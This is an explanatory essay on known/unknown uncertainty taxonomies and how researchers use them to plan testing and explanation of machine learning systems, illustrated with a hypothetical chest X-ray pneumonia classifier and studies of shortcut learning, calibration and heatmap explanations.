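# Uncertainty taxonomies for validating and explaining machine learning decision systems

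## Knowns, unknowns and the evaluation of machine learning systems

An uncertainty taxonomy sorts what somebody knows and does not know. The most familiar has four categories: known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. Defence engineers used parts of it in the 1960s to argue about the cost of weapons. By 2018, researchers were applying all four categories to machine learning to decide what to test before a system goes into use and what to explain to the people who depend on it.

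A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. For instance, the developers of a hypothetical hospital tool that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays collect tens of thousands of old images, each labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" by a radiologist. Training software runs most of these images (the training data) through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the labels. The developers use the remaining images (the test data) to score the finished model. For each image, the model gives a label and a confidence, such as "pneumonia, 93%". The hospital then uses the tool on new patients.

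The test score predicts performance on new patients only to the extent that they resemble those in the data. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the draft textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes training data as an incomplete proxy for the real world. Most models also rest on what he calls the closed set assumption, that no classes exist beyond those in the data. A model trained only on cats and dogs will label a fox as a cat or a dog. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so anything missing from the collection is also missing from the test.

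### Where the vocabulary comes from

Lighter's *unknown unknowns* (2011), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a possible use of the phrase in a 1950 social work journal and a definite one in a 1969 US Senate hearing on defence spending. The hearing concerned the difficulty of pricing a weapon before engineers had finished developing it. By then the phrase was common enough to have a short form, "unk-unk".

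The distinction was originally about cost. The OSD Historical Office's *Adapting to Flexible Response*, an official Pentagon history of weapons buying, recounts a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association. Hudson Drake, who took part for the contractor North American Rockwell, argued that contractors can estimate fairly precisely the cost of technical problems they know about and believe they can solve, but cannot estimate the cost of "unanticipated unknowns". On the Air Force's C-5A transport, for example, engineers had to develop beryllium brakes after the standard carbon or alloy steel ones proved inadequate. Drake thought that no existing procedure could eliminate such surprises before a contract was signed, and every project in the association's review had needed substantial technical revision during engineering development.

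Contractors had an obvious interest in this argument, since "unknown unknowns" could excuse an overrun as well as explain it. The same history includes a counterexample, the Mark II electronics system for the F-111 aircraft, whose estimated cost rose from $425 million to $1.09 billion between June 1966 and January 1968. William George, an analyst in the Pentagon comptroller's office, looked for the usual causes of an overrun and found no major unexpected problems. He blamed unrealistic cost estimates on both sides and suspected that the contractor had known what it was getting into.

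The phrase "unknown unknowns" reached the wider public on 12 February 2002. CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), records a reporter asking Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, whether any evidence showed Iraq trying or willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports of no direct link. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and that the last tend to be the difficult ones. When a reporter asked whether the Iraqi link was an unknown unknown, he would not say. Another objected that the original question was about what evidence Rumsfeld knew of, not about anything unknowable.

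In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld traces the idea to a conversation with William Graham, a former head of NASA, when the two sat on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. Members worried that some intelligence briefers treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. The same worry applies to software, where a clean set of test results may mean only that nobody wrote the test that would have failed.

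Rumsfeld named three categories. The philosopher Žižek added a fourth, "unknown knowns", or things people do not know that they know, in a 2004 magazine article, *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture*. He was referring to the disavowed beliefs and practices behind the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Kerwin (1993) had already included the idea as "tacit knowing" in *None too solid*, an article on medical ignorance that also listed known unknowns, unknown unknowns, error, taboo and denial.

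### Two questions and four cells

Smithson (2019), in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, shows how later writers condensed Kerwin's account into a two-way table. The table classifies the knowledge of a person, team or model (the "knower") by whether the knower has a piece of knowledge and whether the knower is aware of having or lacking it.

| | The knower has the knowledge | The knower lacks the knowledge |
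|---|---|---|
| **The knower is aware of this** | Known known | Known unknown |
| **The knower is unaware of this** | Unknown known | Unknown unknown |

In "known unknown", the noun "unknown" marks a gap and the adjective "known" marks awareness of it. The table has no separate place for error, taboo or denial, and authors disagree about what an unknown known is. Kerwin uses the term for unspoken skill, and Žižek uses it for disavowed belief. In machine learning papers it usually means something that people know but that lies outside the model's scope. Valdenegro-Toro stays closer to the literal sense, a model unaware of knowledge it has, though he adds that this concerns the designers more than the model. His example is transformers, the design behind today's language models, which had properties that their makers had not noticed. The discussion below uses the usual machine learning sense.

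Smithson mainly objects to people using these labels without saying who is attributing ignorance to whom. Bob can claim that "Ann does not know that she does not know X", but Ann cannot claim this about herself in the present tense. Either she believes she knows X and so cannot also think that belief is false, or she has never thought of X and so cannot name it. A development team therefore cannot list its own current unknown unknowns, but it can ask outsiders or wait to find out.

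Smithson also separates two conditions within the bottom right-hand cell: false conviction, in which a person believes something that is wrong, and unawareness, in which the possibility has not occurred to the person at all. He thinks this is probably the most important distinction within the cell, because the two affect people differently when somebody else points them out, and call for different adjustments to their view of the world. Checking several sources, raising the standard of proof or trying to explain the matter to a novice can expose a false conviction. These methods are little help to someone who has no belief to check. The obvious remedy for unawareness is to spend time with people who know different things, though Smithson notes that most of us prefer the company of people like ourselves.

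A confident error, which is a wrong output with high confidence, is the closest thing to a false conviction in a model. Some machine learning researchers call this an unknown unknown, even when the developers know that such errors occur.

### Terms for testing, explanation and confidence

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it meets the needs of the people it is for. Software engineers learn the difference as two questions, "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?", which course slides from UC Irvine list beside Barry Boehm's 1984 definitions. Verification might show that the X-ray tool catches 95% of the pneumonia cases in the test data and answers within two seconds, but validation would have to show that doctors who use it treat the right patients sooner.

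Verification and validation are both harder with machine learning than with ordinary software. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford, 2018) attributes the difficulty of verification to the software's technical complexity, and the difficulty of validation to the people and procedures around the software, which make its effects hard to measure. Machine learning systems can also be hard to specify. Nobody can write down in pixels what pneumonia looks like, so the labelled examples serve as much of the specification, and any gap in the examples is a gap in the specification.

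The definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI are still under discussion. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) announced a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, in August 2026, and these definitions were the first topic on which NIST particularly wanted comments.

Explanation has long been associated with both kinds of checking. Preece and colleagues recall that in the 1980s, developers of AI systems distinguished a request for a trace of the system's working ("How did you come up with X?") from a request for its rationale ("Why do you believe X?"). Explanations are divided in a similar way today. A transparency-based explanation draws on the model's internal states, for instance in a picture of which parts of the network respond to an X-ray. A post-hoc explanation justifies the output afterwards by other means, such as similar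 earlier X-rays or a simpler model that approximates the real one. Because a post-hoc explanation is not meant to show how the model actually works, it can be persuasive and still be wrong about the model's workings.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If the X-ray tool is well calibrated, then among all the images on which it reports 80% confidence, about 80 in 100 of its answers are right, and the same holds at every other level:

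P(answer is correct | confidence = α) = α, for every α between 0 and 1.

Valdenegro-Toro points out that calibration can be measured only over a set of predictions, never for a single one. He also describes a way to cheat. A tool that is right on 90% of images and outputs 90% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but a radiologist could not use its confidence to choose which images to look at again.

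Low confidence can have different causes, which are usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro's example is measuring a table with a ruler: each reading comes out slightly different, however many are taken. Disagreement between radiologists over a label is also aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. His example is a model trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats until it is trained on more pictures of them. Researchers estimate the two separately with formulas, some of which use entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

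### The model as a third knower

Listing a program as a knower alongside its developers and users is useful because the three have different information, and failures often arise from these differences. Preece and colleagues observe that a model works entirely from its input data, while a human decision-maker may also be able to observe the surroundings directly. A radiologist, for example, can go and look at the patient. The developers have probably never visited the ward, but they have the code and the training data, which the radiologist has not seen.

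A model "knows" how to handle a type of case if its outputs on such cases are reliably correct. It is "aware" of a gap in its knowledge if its confidence drops on the cases it tends to get wrong. Both terms are shorthand for outputs and numbers that anyone can check, and neither implies that the model has a mind. Low confidence doesn't identify the gap, since a model can report the same 55% confidence when the image is blurred as when the patient has a rare chest deformity.

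The same fact can fall in a different cell for each of the three knowers. David Barnhart made the general point, in the mailing-list thread that Lighter was answering, that what is unknown to one group may be known to another. Four cases from the invented hospital illustrate this.

The first image is typical. The patient has ordinary pneumonia, the training data holds thousands of similar X-rays, and the tool outputs "pneumonia, 96%". This is a known known in every sense, because the developers expected the tool to handle such a case, the radiologist agrees with the answer, and the confidence is appropriately high.

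On another day the patient moves during the exposure and the image is blurred. The tool outputs "pneumonia, 55%". This is a known unknown for the model, in the thin sense just given. It is also one for the developers if they foresaw bad images and set the tool to pass low-confidence cases to a person, which researchers call abstention. Much of the uncertainty is aleatoric, because more images with the same blur would not recover the lost detail. A second, sharper exposure might settle the diagnosis. If the training data contained hardly any blurred images, part of the uncertainty is also epistemic.

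The awkward case is the small mark that portable scanners leave in the corner of the image. Staff use these scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so in the training data the mark is associated with sicker patients and more pneumonia. Every radiologist in the building knows this, but the developers never considered it. Training favours any pattern that helps to match the labels, and the model has learned to treat the mark as a sign of pneumonia. It labels a patient with a broken hip and clear lungs, X-rayed in bed, as "pneumonia, 94%".

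That output is a confident error. For the developers, its cause is an unknown unknown of the unaware kind, because they hold no mistaken belief about scanner marks that someone could correct. In the machine learning papers' sense, it is an unknown known, because the mark's meaning is outside the model's scope but known to the radiologists. However, the radiologists do not know that the tool relies on the mark. Smithson, replying to a reader of his article, agreed that unforeseen relationships between things people already know about are an important subcategory of unknown unknowns, and gave interactions between medicines as an example. Testing would not have revealed the problem either, because the test data came from the same hospital and carries the same marks, so the shortcut probably raised the score.

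In the last case, a patient arrives with a disease that nobody has seen before. It is an unknown unknown for everyone. The radiologist has no name for the shadow on the lung, and the tool can only choose between two existing labels. The tool's confidence depends partly on luck. It may be high if the shadow happens to resemble pneumonia. If the shadow resembles nothing in the training data, confidence may fall, which gives the radiologist a reason to look again but no hint of what to look for. Once doctors have described the disease and labelled a few hundred images of it, the same X-ray can be included in the next round of training data.

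## The four-cell classification and what it assigns to testing and explanation

Two papers from 2018 turned the four cells into a plan for testing and explaining machine learning systems. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, examines why researchers could not agree on what "explainable" means. *Hows and Whys*, by Preece and colleagues, considers how a public body should evaluate a system that shares its decisions with a person. Alun Preece and Dave Braines worked on both. Neither paper reports an experiment, and their definitions differ enough that the same X-ray can fall in different cells.

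### Four communities and two kinds of checking

In the stakeholder paper, Preece and colleagues trace the disagreement to four communities with different reasons for wanting explanations. Developers build applications and want help with testing and debugging. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want evidence of fairness and someone to hold accountable. Users have to decide whether to act on an output and may have to justify their choice.

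"Users" is a broad category. If an insurance company prices its policies with an AI tool, the users include the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients. One person can also belong to several communities, like a criminologist who builds a prediction tool for her own research and worries about its effect on society. The authors remark that the research literature on explanation barely mentions users, although disappointed users would be the most likely cause of another "AI winter", a loss of investment like the one that followed the boom of the 1980s.

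The authors then connect each community to verification or validation. Transparency-based explanations suit verification because the inside of the system matters there. Post-hoc explanations are often useful for validation, which is more about what the system does and fails to do. Developers and theorists therefore lean towards verification and transparency, and users and ethicists towards validation and post-hoc explanation. This claim is too general, as the authors warn it might be when they make it "at risk of overgeneralising".

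### The cells in the two papers

In the stakeholder paper, Preece and colleagues identify which communities care about each cell, but they name a kind of explanation for only one cell.

| Cell | What it contains | Testing | Explanation | Most concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | The available training and test data | Verification by standard tests, reported as accuracy | Transparency-based | All four communities, developers above all |
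| Known unknowns | The queries, predictions and behaviours the system should handle | Accuracy from verification serves as an estimate; feedback in use catches bad outputs | None named | Users, who get their value here; theorists, who study how models manage it |
| Unknown knowns | Things outside the system's scope but "known more widely" | Validation | None named | Ethicists, because some biases belong here |
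| Unknown unknowns | No definition given | No test; suggested protections include using several models together and building models that register their own uncertainty | None named | All four communities |

In the public sector paper, Preece and colleagues leave out the communities and say more about explanation.

| Cell | What it contains | Testing | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | What the system's creators know the model should know, within the bounds of the training data | Verification, with retraining where necessary | Transparency-based, for debugging |
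| Known unknowns | Queries the creators expect the system to handle | Validation, ultimately through feedback data | Post-hoc, for users' trust |
| Unknown knowns | Things outside the machine's scope but within the human decision-maker's knowledge and judgement | Validation of person and machine together, through feedback data | Either kind, to reveal what the machine lacks |
| Unknown unknowns | Things outside both the model's scope and the decision-maker's knowledge | Validation of whatever protection the organisation has chosen | None named |

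In the stakeholder paper, the known knowns are a collection of files. The developers score the model on some of them to estimate how it will do on new cases. In the public sector paper, the known knowns are more like a list of abilities, and a good test score is not enough to establish how the system will do on new queries, so someone has to validate it.

A hospital that followed the stakeholder paper could use the X-ray tool's test score to estimate its performance, while one that followed the public sector paper would also have to track what happened to patients, which recent evidence favours. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two image models on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then ran them on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured each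 model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen image with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the eight conditions labelled at both American sites, one model's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford.

The cut-off scores transferred much less well. A model flags a condition when its score passes a cut-off, and the researchers had tuned the cut-offs on NIH images. With those cut-offs, the same model caught 42.4% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH and 0.8% of them at Stanford. Patients at another hospital are known unknowns, because any developer planning to sell the tool would list them among the cases it should handle. The test score was a poor estimate of performance on them. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes an earlier case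 in which models lost half their predictive performance on images from a different hospital system.

A developer who reports 95% accuracy has evidence about the known knowns, only indirect evidence about the known unknowns, and no assurance about the unknown knowns or the unknown unknowns. Anyone buying the tool can ask what the developer did about each of the four cells.

### Whose knowledge the cells describe

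Smithson's complaint, that people use these labels without saying who is attributing ignorance to whom, applies to both papers.

In the stakeholder paper, the known knowns belong to whoever holds the data, and the known unknowns depend on what the designers intend the system to do. For unknown knowns, Preece and colleagues switch to "the perspective of the AI system" and contrast it with everyone else's. They name no knower for the unknown unknowns. In the public sector paper, the top two cells of the table describe the creators' expectations of the model, the third compares the model with the human decision-maker, and the last covers what both lack. So neither paper classifies a single knower's knowledge by the two questions of the original table.

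Classifying gaps by what the decision-maker knows, rather than by what is "known more widely", has practical consequences. Suppose the developers of the X-ray tool left children out of the training data, and everyone on the development team knows this but the doctor on the night shift does not. Under the stakeholder paper, the gap is an unknown known because people outside the system know about it. Under the public sector paper, it is an unknown unknown because neither the model nor the decision-maker has the information. Yet one line in the manual would fix it, which is not true of a disease that nobody has ever seen.

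The four cases from the invented hospital show how much a case's classification depends on the definitions. The first was a new patient with ordinary pneumonia. Sorted by type of case, this is a known known. But the stakeholder paper puts only the existing data in that cell, so a new patient's image, however typical, is a known unknown because the developers know the question but not the answer. Under the public sector paper's definitions, the case could fit either cell, since typical pneumonia is something the creators know the model should know, and the new image is also a query they expect it to handle. The hospital would want to know which cell applies because that paper prescribes verification for one and validation for the other.

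The stakeholder paper classes the blurred image as a known unknown as long as reading blurred images is part of the tool's job. The public sector paper adds that known unknowns should be "predictable" from the model's training. If the training data held hardly any blurred images, this one fails that condition and becomes an unknown known, because any radiologist would recognise the blur and ask for a second exposure. The tool's 55% confidence doesn't affect the classification in either paper.

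The scanner mark is hard to classify, although it looks like an unknown known in both papers. In the public sector paper, it counts as one only while a local radiologist is making the decision. If a temporary doctor who has never seen that scanner takes over, the same mark becomes an unknown unknown. The stakeholder paper counts training and test data as known knowns, and the marked images are in that data. The developers have the files and the right labels, and the tool scores well on them, but calling the data "known" hides the fact that the developers don't know which features the tool is using.

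Both papers initially classify the new disease as an unknown unknown. The stakeholder paper reclassifies it as an unknown known when somebody publishes a description of it, while the public sector paper does so when the doctor using the tool reads that description.

### The person and the machine in one loop

The public sector paper singles out the decision-maker because Preece and colleagues evaluate a person and a machine deciding together. They adapt the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the military strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making.

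In the hospital, the loop begins with the X-ray as input data. The model, which a learning algorithm has built from the training data, turns the X-ray into a label and a confidence. The radiologist brings judgement, which the authors describe as a mixture of knowledge, experience and wisdom. Explanations pass between the model and the radiologist at this point. The decision can range from a human choice informed by the machine's advice to a machine choice that the human may veto. Somebody then acts on it, for instance by starting antibiotics. The results become feedback data, which the developers can add to the training data if the model needs retraining.

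The loop shows where someone might catch each kind of failure. With the scanner mark, the radiologist has the first chance, because she can see that the patient has a broken hip and clear lungs, and overrule the tool. She may not do so if she has come to rely on the tool too heavily, a danger the authors point out. They recommend that the machine communicate its uncertainty clearly, but this would not help when the machine is wrong and reports low uncertainty.

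The paper recommends that feedback record the system's impacts as well as its outputs. For a radiology tool, a record of outputs would show how often the radiologist agreed with it, and a record of impacts would show whether patients got the right treatment sooner. Doctors prescribe some drugs on solid evidence of benefit without knowing how they work at the molecular level, and the paper suggests that evidence of impact could also justify using an AI system whose workings remain obscure. Even a proven intervention, however, may fail in a new setting because of unknown knowns or unknown unknowns.

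Feedback arrives after the harm and covers only errors that somebody notices. It may never include a patient with a missed pneumonia who goes home and recovers slowly. Unknown knowns sometimes allow a quicker method, because the people who hold the missing knowledge have already written some of it down.

In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) trained text models to predict X-ray findings using only the discharge notes from patients' earlier admissions. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the text model reached an AUROC of 0.712 without using any images. The researchers then paired each patient who had a condition with one who did not but whose predicted risk, based on the notes, was almost the same. Their image model's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.879 on the full test set to 0.722 on these matched pairs, where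 inferring a patient's history could not help. Its performance dropped on all 13 labels.

One explanation is that the image model was detecting signs of the patient's history in the image, so its output partly repeated what the doctor already knew. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a pneumothorax detector scored high partly because some images already showed a chest drain, meaning that doctors had found the pneumothorax and begun treating it. The other explanation is that high-risk patients without the condition have X-rays that are harder to read. The study can't separate the two, but it shows that developers can test part of this cell before deployment by asking what clinicians know and splitting the test data accordingly.

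The public sector paper also describes a "data-oriented" strategy, in which an organisation collects data to enlarge the known knowns and so moves work from validation to verification. This makes sense for blurred images but less for the scanner mark, because more images from the same hospital would carry the mark too.

### Six recipients of explanations

The stakeholder paper's four communities grew out of six roles around a machine learning system, which the same five authors distinguished in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018). That paper uses "explainability" for post-hoc information about the causes of an output and "transparency" for information about the system's inner workings and training data. One of its examples is a system that advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment.

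| Role | In the medical example | What the role needs |
|---|---|---|
| Creators, who build or own the system | The software company and collaborating clinicians | Explainability and transparency |
| Operators, who give it inputs and receive outputs | Medical professionals | Explainability; transparency if they need it to ask good questions |
| Executors, who make the decision | Medical professionals, the patient | Explainability |
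| Decision-subjects, whom the decision affects | The patient | Explainability; sometimes transparency |
| Data-subjects, whose personal data trained it | Other patients, people in earlier studies | Transparency only |
| Examiners, who audit or investigate it | A professional regulator | Explainability and transparency |

The authors disagreed about who the executor is in this example. The doctor makes a choice based on the system's advice and is responsible for it, but the patient has the final say on treatment. People in different roles can also have opposing interests. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender fears that applicants who know this will game the system.

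Data-subjects need only transparency because they never see an output. They may want to know what happens to their data. If a hospital deletes a patient's X-rays at her request, a neural network trained on them does not change until someone retrains it, whereas a system that looks up similar past cases changes immediately.

### Do developers look inside while users look at results?

There is a reasonable case for the stakeholder paper's division of labour. A picture of a network's internal activity may mean something to the network's developer but nothing to a radiologist. Preece and colleagues worry that such pictures could make users distrust a system because its workings look "alien". If the picture highlights something plausible, users may take it as confirmation of what they already thought. Extra detail can also overwhelm people. Similar past cases are easier to use, and experts in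 many fields already use them to explain things.

But the details of the stakeholder paper do not fit the division well. Its example of verification is cross-validation, in which developers train the model on part of the data, score it on the rest, and then rotate the parts. This compares outputs with labels and does not require looking inside the model. The paper's tools for developers include LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a single case, and influence functions, which identify the training examples that most affected an output. The paper itself classes both with post-hoc explanation. The division is also hard to reconcile with *Interpretable to Whom?*, in which creators need both kinds of information and data-subjects need only transparency. The stakeholder paper instead places data-subjects closest to the ethicists, who supposedly prefer post-hoc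 explanations. This last conflict is partly a matter of terminology, since Tomsett and colleagues count facts about the training data as transparency.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) offers a better way to match people with explanations. He starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Zednik takes to be things the person could cite to explain what the system did. Different people need different elements. When a bank scores loan applications by machine, the teller needs to know the format for entering a date of birth, and the manager who approves loans needs to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator needs to find out whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk, and none of the three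 needs the network's internal numbers.

Zednik sorts these needs with four questions, which he takes from the neuroscientist David Marr's account of how to explain a mind or brain:

- What does the system do? The answer is a function, f, from the system's input states to its output states.
- Why does it do that? The answer is the relationship in the outside world, f′, that f tracks.
- How does it get from input to output? The answer is the series of steps in between.
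- Where do those steps happen? The answer is a piece of hardware.

For the X-ray tool, f maps pixels to labels. The developers hope that f′ is the relationship between shadows on the lung and pneumonia, but for the patient with the broken hip it is the relationship between bedside scanning and pneumonia. The tool can perform very well on the test data even when f′ is the wrong relationship.

According to Zednik, operators mostly ask what-questions, while executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects mostly ask why-questions. How- and where-questions are mainly for creators. Answering a why-question means "looking out" at the world in which the system learned and operates, and answering a how-question means "looking inside" the system. Zednik's account matches the stakeholder paper's in that creators look inside and most other people look out, but the two differ on methods. Zednik's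 main example is a heatmap that works backwards from the output through the network's connections to find the pixels most responsible. Under the stakeholder paper's definition, this is a transparency-based explanation because it comes from the model's internal states. Yet Zednik finds uses for it in nearly every role. An operator can trace a strange output to a badly entered value, a creator can see which parts of the image the system could ignore, and executors and examiners can check whether the system is responding to the right thing.

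Zednik illustrates the last use with a story, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs. A heatmap would have highlighted the clouds. A heatmap of the X-ray tool might similarly highlight the corner of the image, where a radiologist would recognise the scanner mark but the developers would see only a bright corner. The transparency-based explanation then reveals an unknown known, but only when a user looks at it. The public sector paper allows for this by including both kinds of explanation in that cell. Zednik also recognises that a heatmap answers a why-question only if the highlighted pixels look like something the viewer can name.

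Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help catch real errors, using LIME, SHAP (another common method of crediting parts of the input) and Grad-CAM, which draws on the network's internal features. For every condition that a model flagged, they measured how far the heat was concentrated on the chest, then checked whether this measure helped identify wrong flags beyond what the model's confidence already indicated. It hardly helped, and for one model in Hanoi it made wrong flags harder to identify. Of that model's flags, 56.6% were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half cut the error rate to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps cut it only to 50.3%.

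Most of the wrong flags were based on evidence inside the chest, just as the right ones were. Fewer than 3% of that same model's flags had heat less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would give, so errors as crude as the scanner-mark one were probably uncommon. No radiologists looked at the maps in the study, and a person might notice things that a concentration score misses. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a sensible-looking heatmap as validation of a particular answer.

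Zednik takes his six roles from Tomsett and colleagues. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that such roles conflate what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient can both be executors, though they require very different explanations. Conversely, nearly everyone involved may want to check a system for bias, and an activist with no technical training may want to try out test cases just as a developer does. Suresh and colleagues therefore classify people by the kind of knowledge they have (formal, practical or personal) and by its subject, and treat their goals separately. Personal knowledge comes from experience and is difficult to write down, so it is likely to include unknown knowns.

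Language models have since made it harder to distinguish transparent from post-hoc explanation. Many of them write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which reads like a record of how they reached the answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust this reasoning because it is plausible, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. A user who asked "how?" could get a rationalisation without being able to tell. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for combining methods of explanation, makes suitability depend on the question, the available evidence and the consequences of error, as well as the type of method.

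### Explanations in layers

Preece and colleagues proposed a single explanation package with three layers, so that each audience could take what it needed. Their example is a system that identifies animals in wildlife photographs.

The bottom layer, traceability, ties the explanation to the model's internal states to show that the system "did the thing right". When the system outputs "gorilla", this layer is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. The authors intend it for developers and theorists. The middle layer, justification, links the heatmap to meaningful features by labelling the parts of the gorilla that the system picked out. It should show that the system "did the right thing" in this case. The top layer, assurance, concerns the system's behaviour in general. For the wildlife system, it consists of examples showing that the system does not label pictures of humans as gorillas. The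 authors intend it for users and ethicists.

They give justification, a post-hoc layer, to both developers and users, which again departs from their division between the communities. The layers also address the main weakness of post-hoc explanations, which is that they can be persuasive and wrong. Each layer links to the one below, so the justification should not be pure rationalisation. But the authors give no method for checking the links, and a label such as "shadow in the lower left lung" could be attached to a heatmap without being the reason for the output.

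Assurance has a different limit. Somebody included pictures of humans because they had thought of that mistake. For the X-ray tool, the equivalent would be pairs of images showing the same lungs with and without the scanner mark. These would expose the shortcut immediately, but only a team that already suspected the mark would make them. The top layer can therefore provide evidence about a suspected mistake, but it offers little protection against one nobody has thought of.

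It is also uncertain whether people would use the layers as intended. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) recommends explanations at several levels for similar reasons and calls for further studies of how different groups of recipients understand them.

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) applies the layers to a military example. Software monitoring cameras in a public market detects what looks like an outbreak of violence, and audio from the scene contains rhythmic chanting. Someone who knows the region recognises a harmless ritual dance. Traceability would show which movements set off the alert, and assurance would show that the system had considered both harmless and aggressive explanations. But the system could justify the conclusion "this is a dance" only if it could reach that conclusion itself, and in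 this version only the person can.

An explanation passes information from the machine to the person, but an unknown known has to pass from the person to the machine. Preece and Cerutti call a system's capacity to take in such information "tellability". The radiologist who spots the scanner mark in a heatmap needs a system with a similar capacity, or at least a way to contact its developers.

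## Other classifications: by error, class, source and reducibility

The four cells are defined by what a person knows, so a scanner mark can change cell when a temporary doctor takes over the shift. Other researchers classify by things that don't depend on who is on duty: a model's errors, the classes it learned, the sources of uncertainty, or whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. Each choice leads to a different test. Two of these schemes also use the phrase "unknown unknown" with a different meaning.

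### By error

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, classify a model's mistakes by how confident the model was, following earlier work by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. A known unknown is a case the model gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one it gets wrong with high confidence. In their example, a model is trained on images of black dogs and white or brown cats. Because colour alone separates the two classes, the model may ignore noses and whiskers and then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

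Whether an error counts as known in this scheme depends only on the model's confidence, even though everyone in the laboratory may know that white dogs exist. The scheme excludes correct answers, unlike the four-cell scoring that some researchers now apply to language models. An error can be classified only after someone has supplied the true label, and the system's designer chooses the threshold between low and high confidence.

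Because the model makes these errors confidently, developers can test for them by asking an expert to check some of its confident answers. Active learning will not find these errors, because developers using it request labels for the cases where the model is least sure. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the expert's time as limited and search for clusters of errors, on the assumption that errors caused by a gap in the training data resemble one another. Other researchers have paid people to hunt for confident errors.

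Despite the name, this scheme's definition of unknown unknowns includes errors whose number can be predicted. If the X-ray tool is perfectly calibrated and gives 10,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 500 of them will be wrong. All 500 count as unknown unknowns, even though the developers could have forecast that number before the tool was used on any patient. The white dogs are different because the model is wrong about nearly all of them, while its confidence suggests that it is nearly always right. A count of confident errors is of little use unless it is compared with the count that the stated confidence predicts.

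### By class

A model built on the closed set assumption can answer only with the classes in its training data. Valdenegro-Toro contrasts this with the open set assumption, on which other classes exist, may turn up in use, and should ideally get the answer "unknown". Researchers call the task of building such models open-set recognition. In their survey of the field, Geng, Huang and Chen divide classes into four kinds according to what the model had to learn from:

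- Known known classes have labelled examples in the training data. For the X-ray tool these are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".
- Known unknown classes are represented only by examples of what the model should not accept, such as a folder of blank exposures and X-rays of hands, which nobody needs to sort any further.
- Unknown known classes have no examples, but the model has some other information about them during training, such as a textbook description of a rare disease.
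- Unknown unknown classes have neither examples nor descriptions.

The natural test is to withhold a class. The developers remove every image of one disease, train the model on the rest, and count how often it assigns that disease to one of the remaining classes. The withheld disease is new to the model but known to the testers who chose it, so a good result shows that the model can reject diseases of roughly the kind they thought of. Road-vehicle safety engineers make a related distinction between known and unknown driving scenarios.

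Confidence alone is an imperfect way to reject inputs unlike the training data. Valdenegro-Toro shows a model trained on handwritten digits and then tested on pictures of clothing. The model assigned high confidence to some of the clothes and low confidence to some ordinary digits.

Valdenegro-Toro also classifies unknown classes differently from the survey. In his table, a model that allows for further classes is dealing with known unknowns, because the model accounts for the possibility that something else may appear, or its designer expects it. Geng, Huang and Chen would say that a fox belongs to an unknown unknown class if it is shown to a model of cats and dogs that has no information about foxes. Valdenegro-Toro adds that open-set recognition only partly covers unknown unknowns, because the possible classes may be infinite and nobody can list them.

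All four kinds assume that the training labels are correct, but a class can also be present in the data under the wrong name. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which community health centres cannot afford CT scanners. Some patients with a cough and shortness of breath have lung cancer, but staff record it as asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on these records has no lung cancer class, even though the data include many cases of it.

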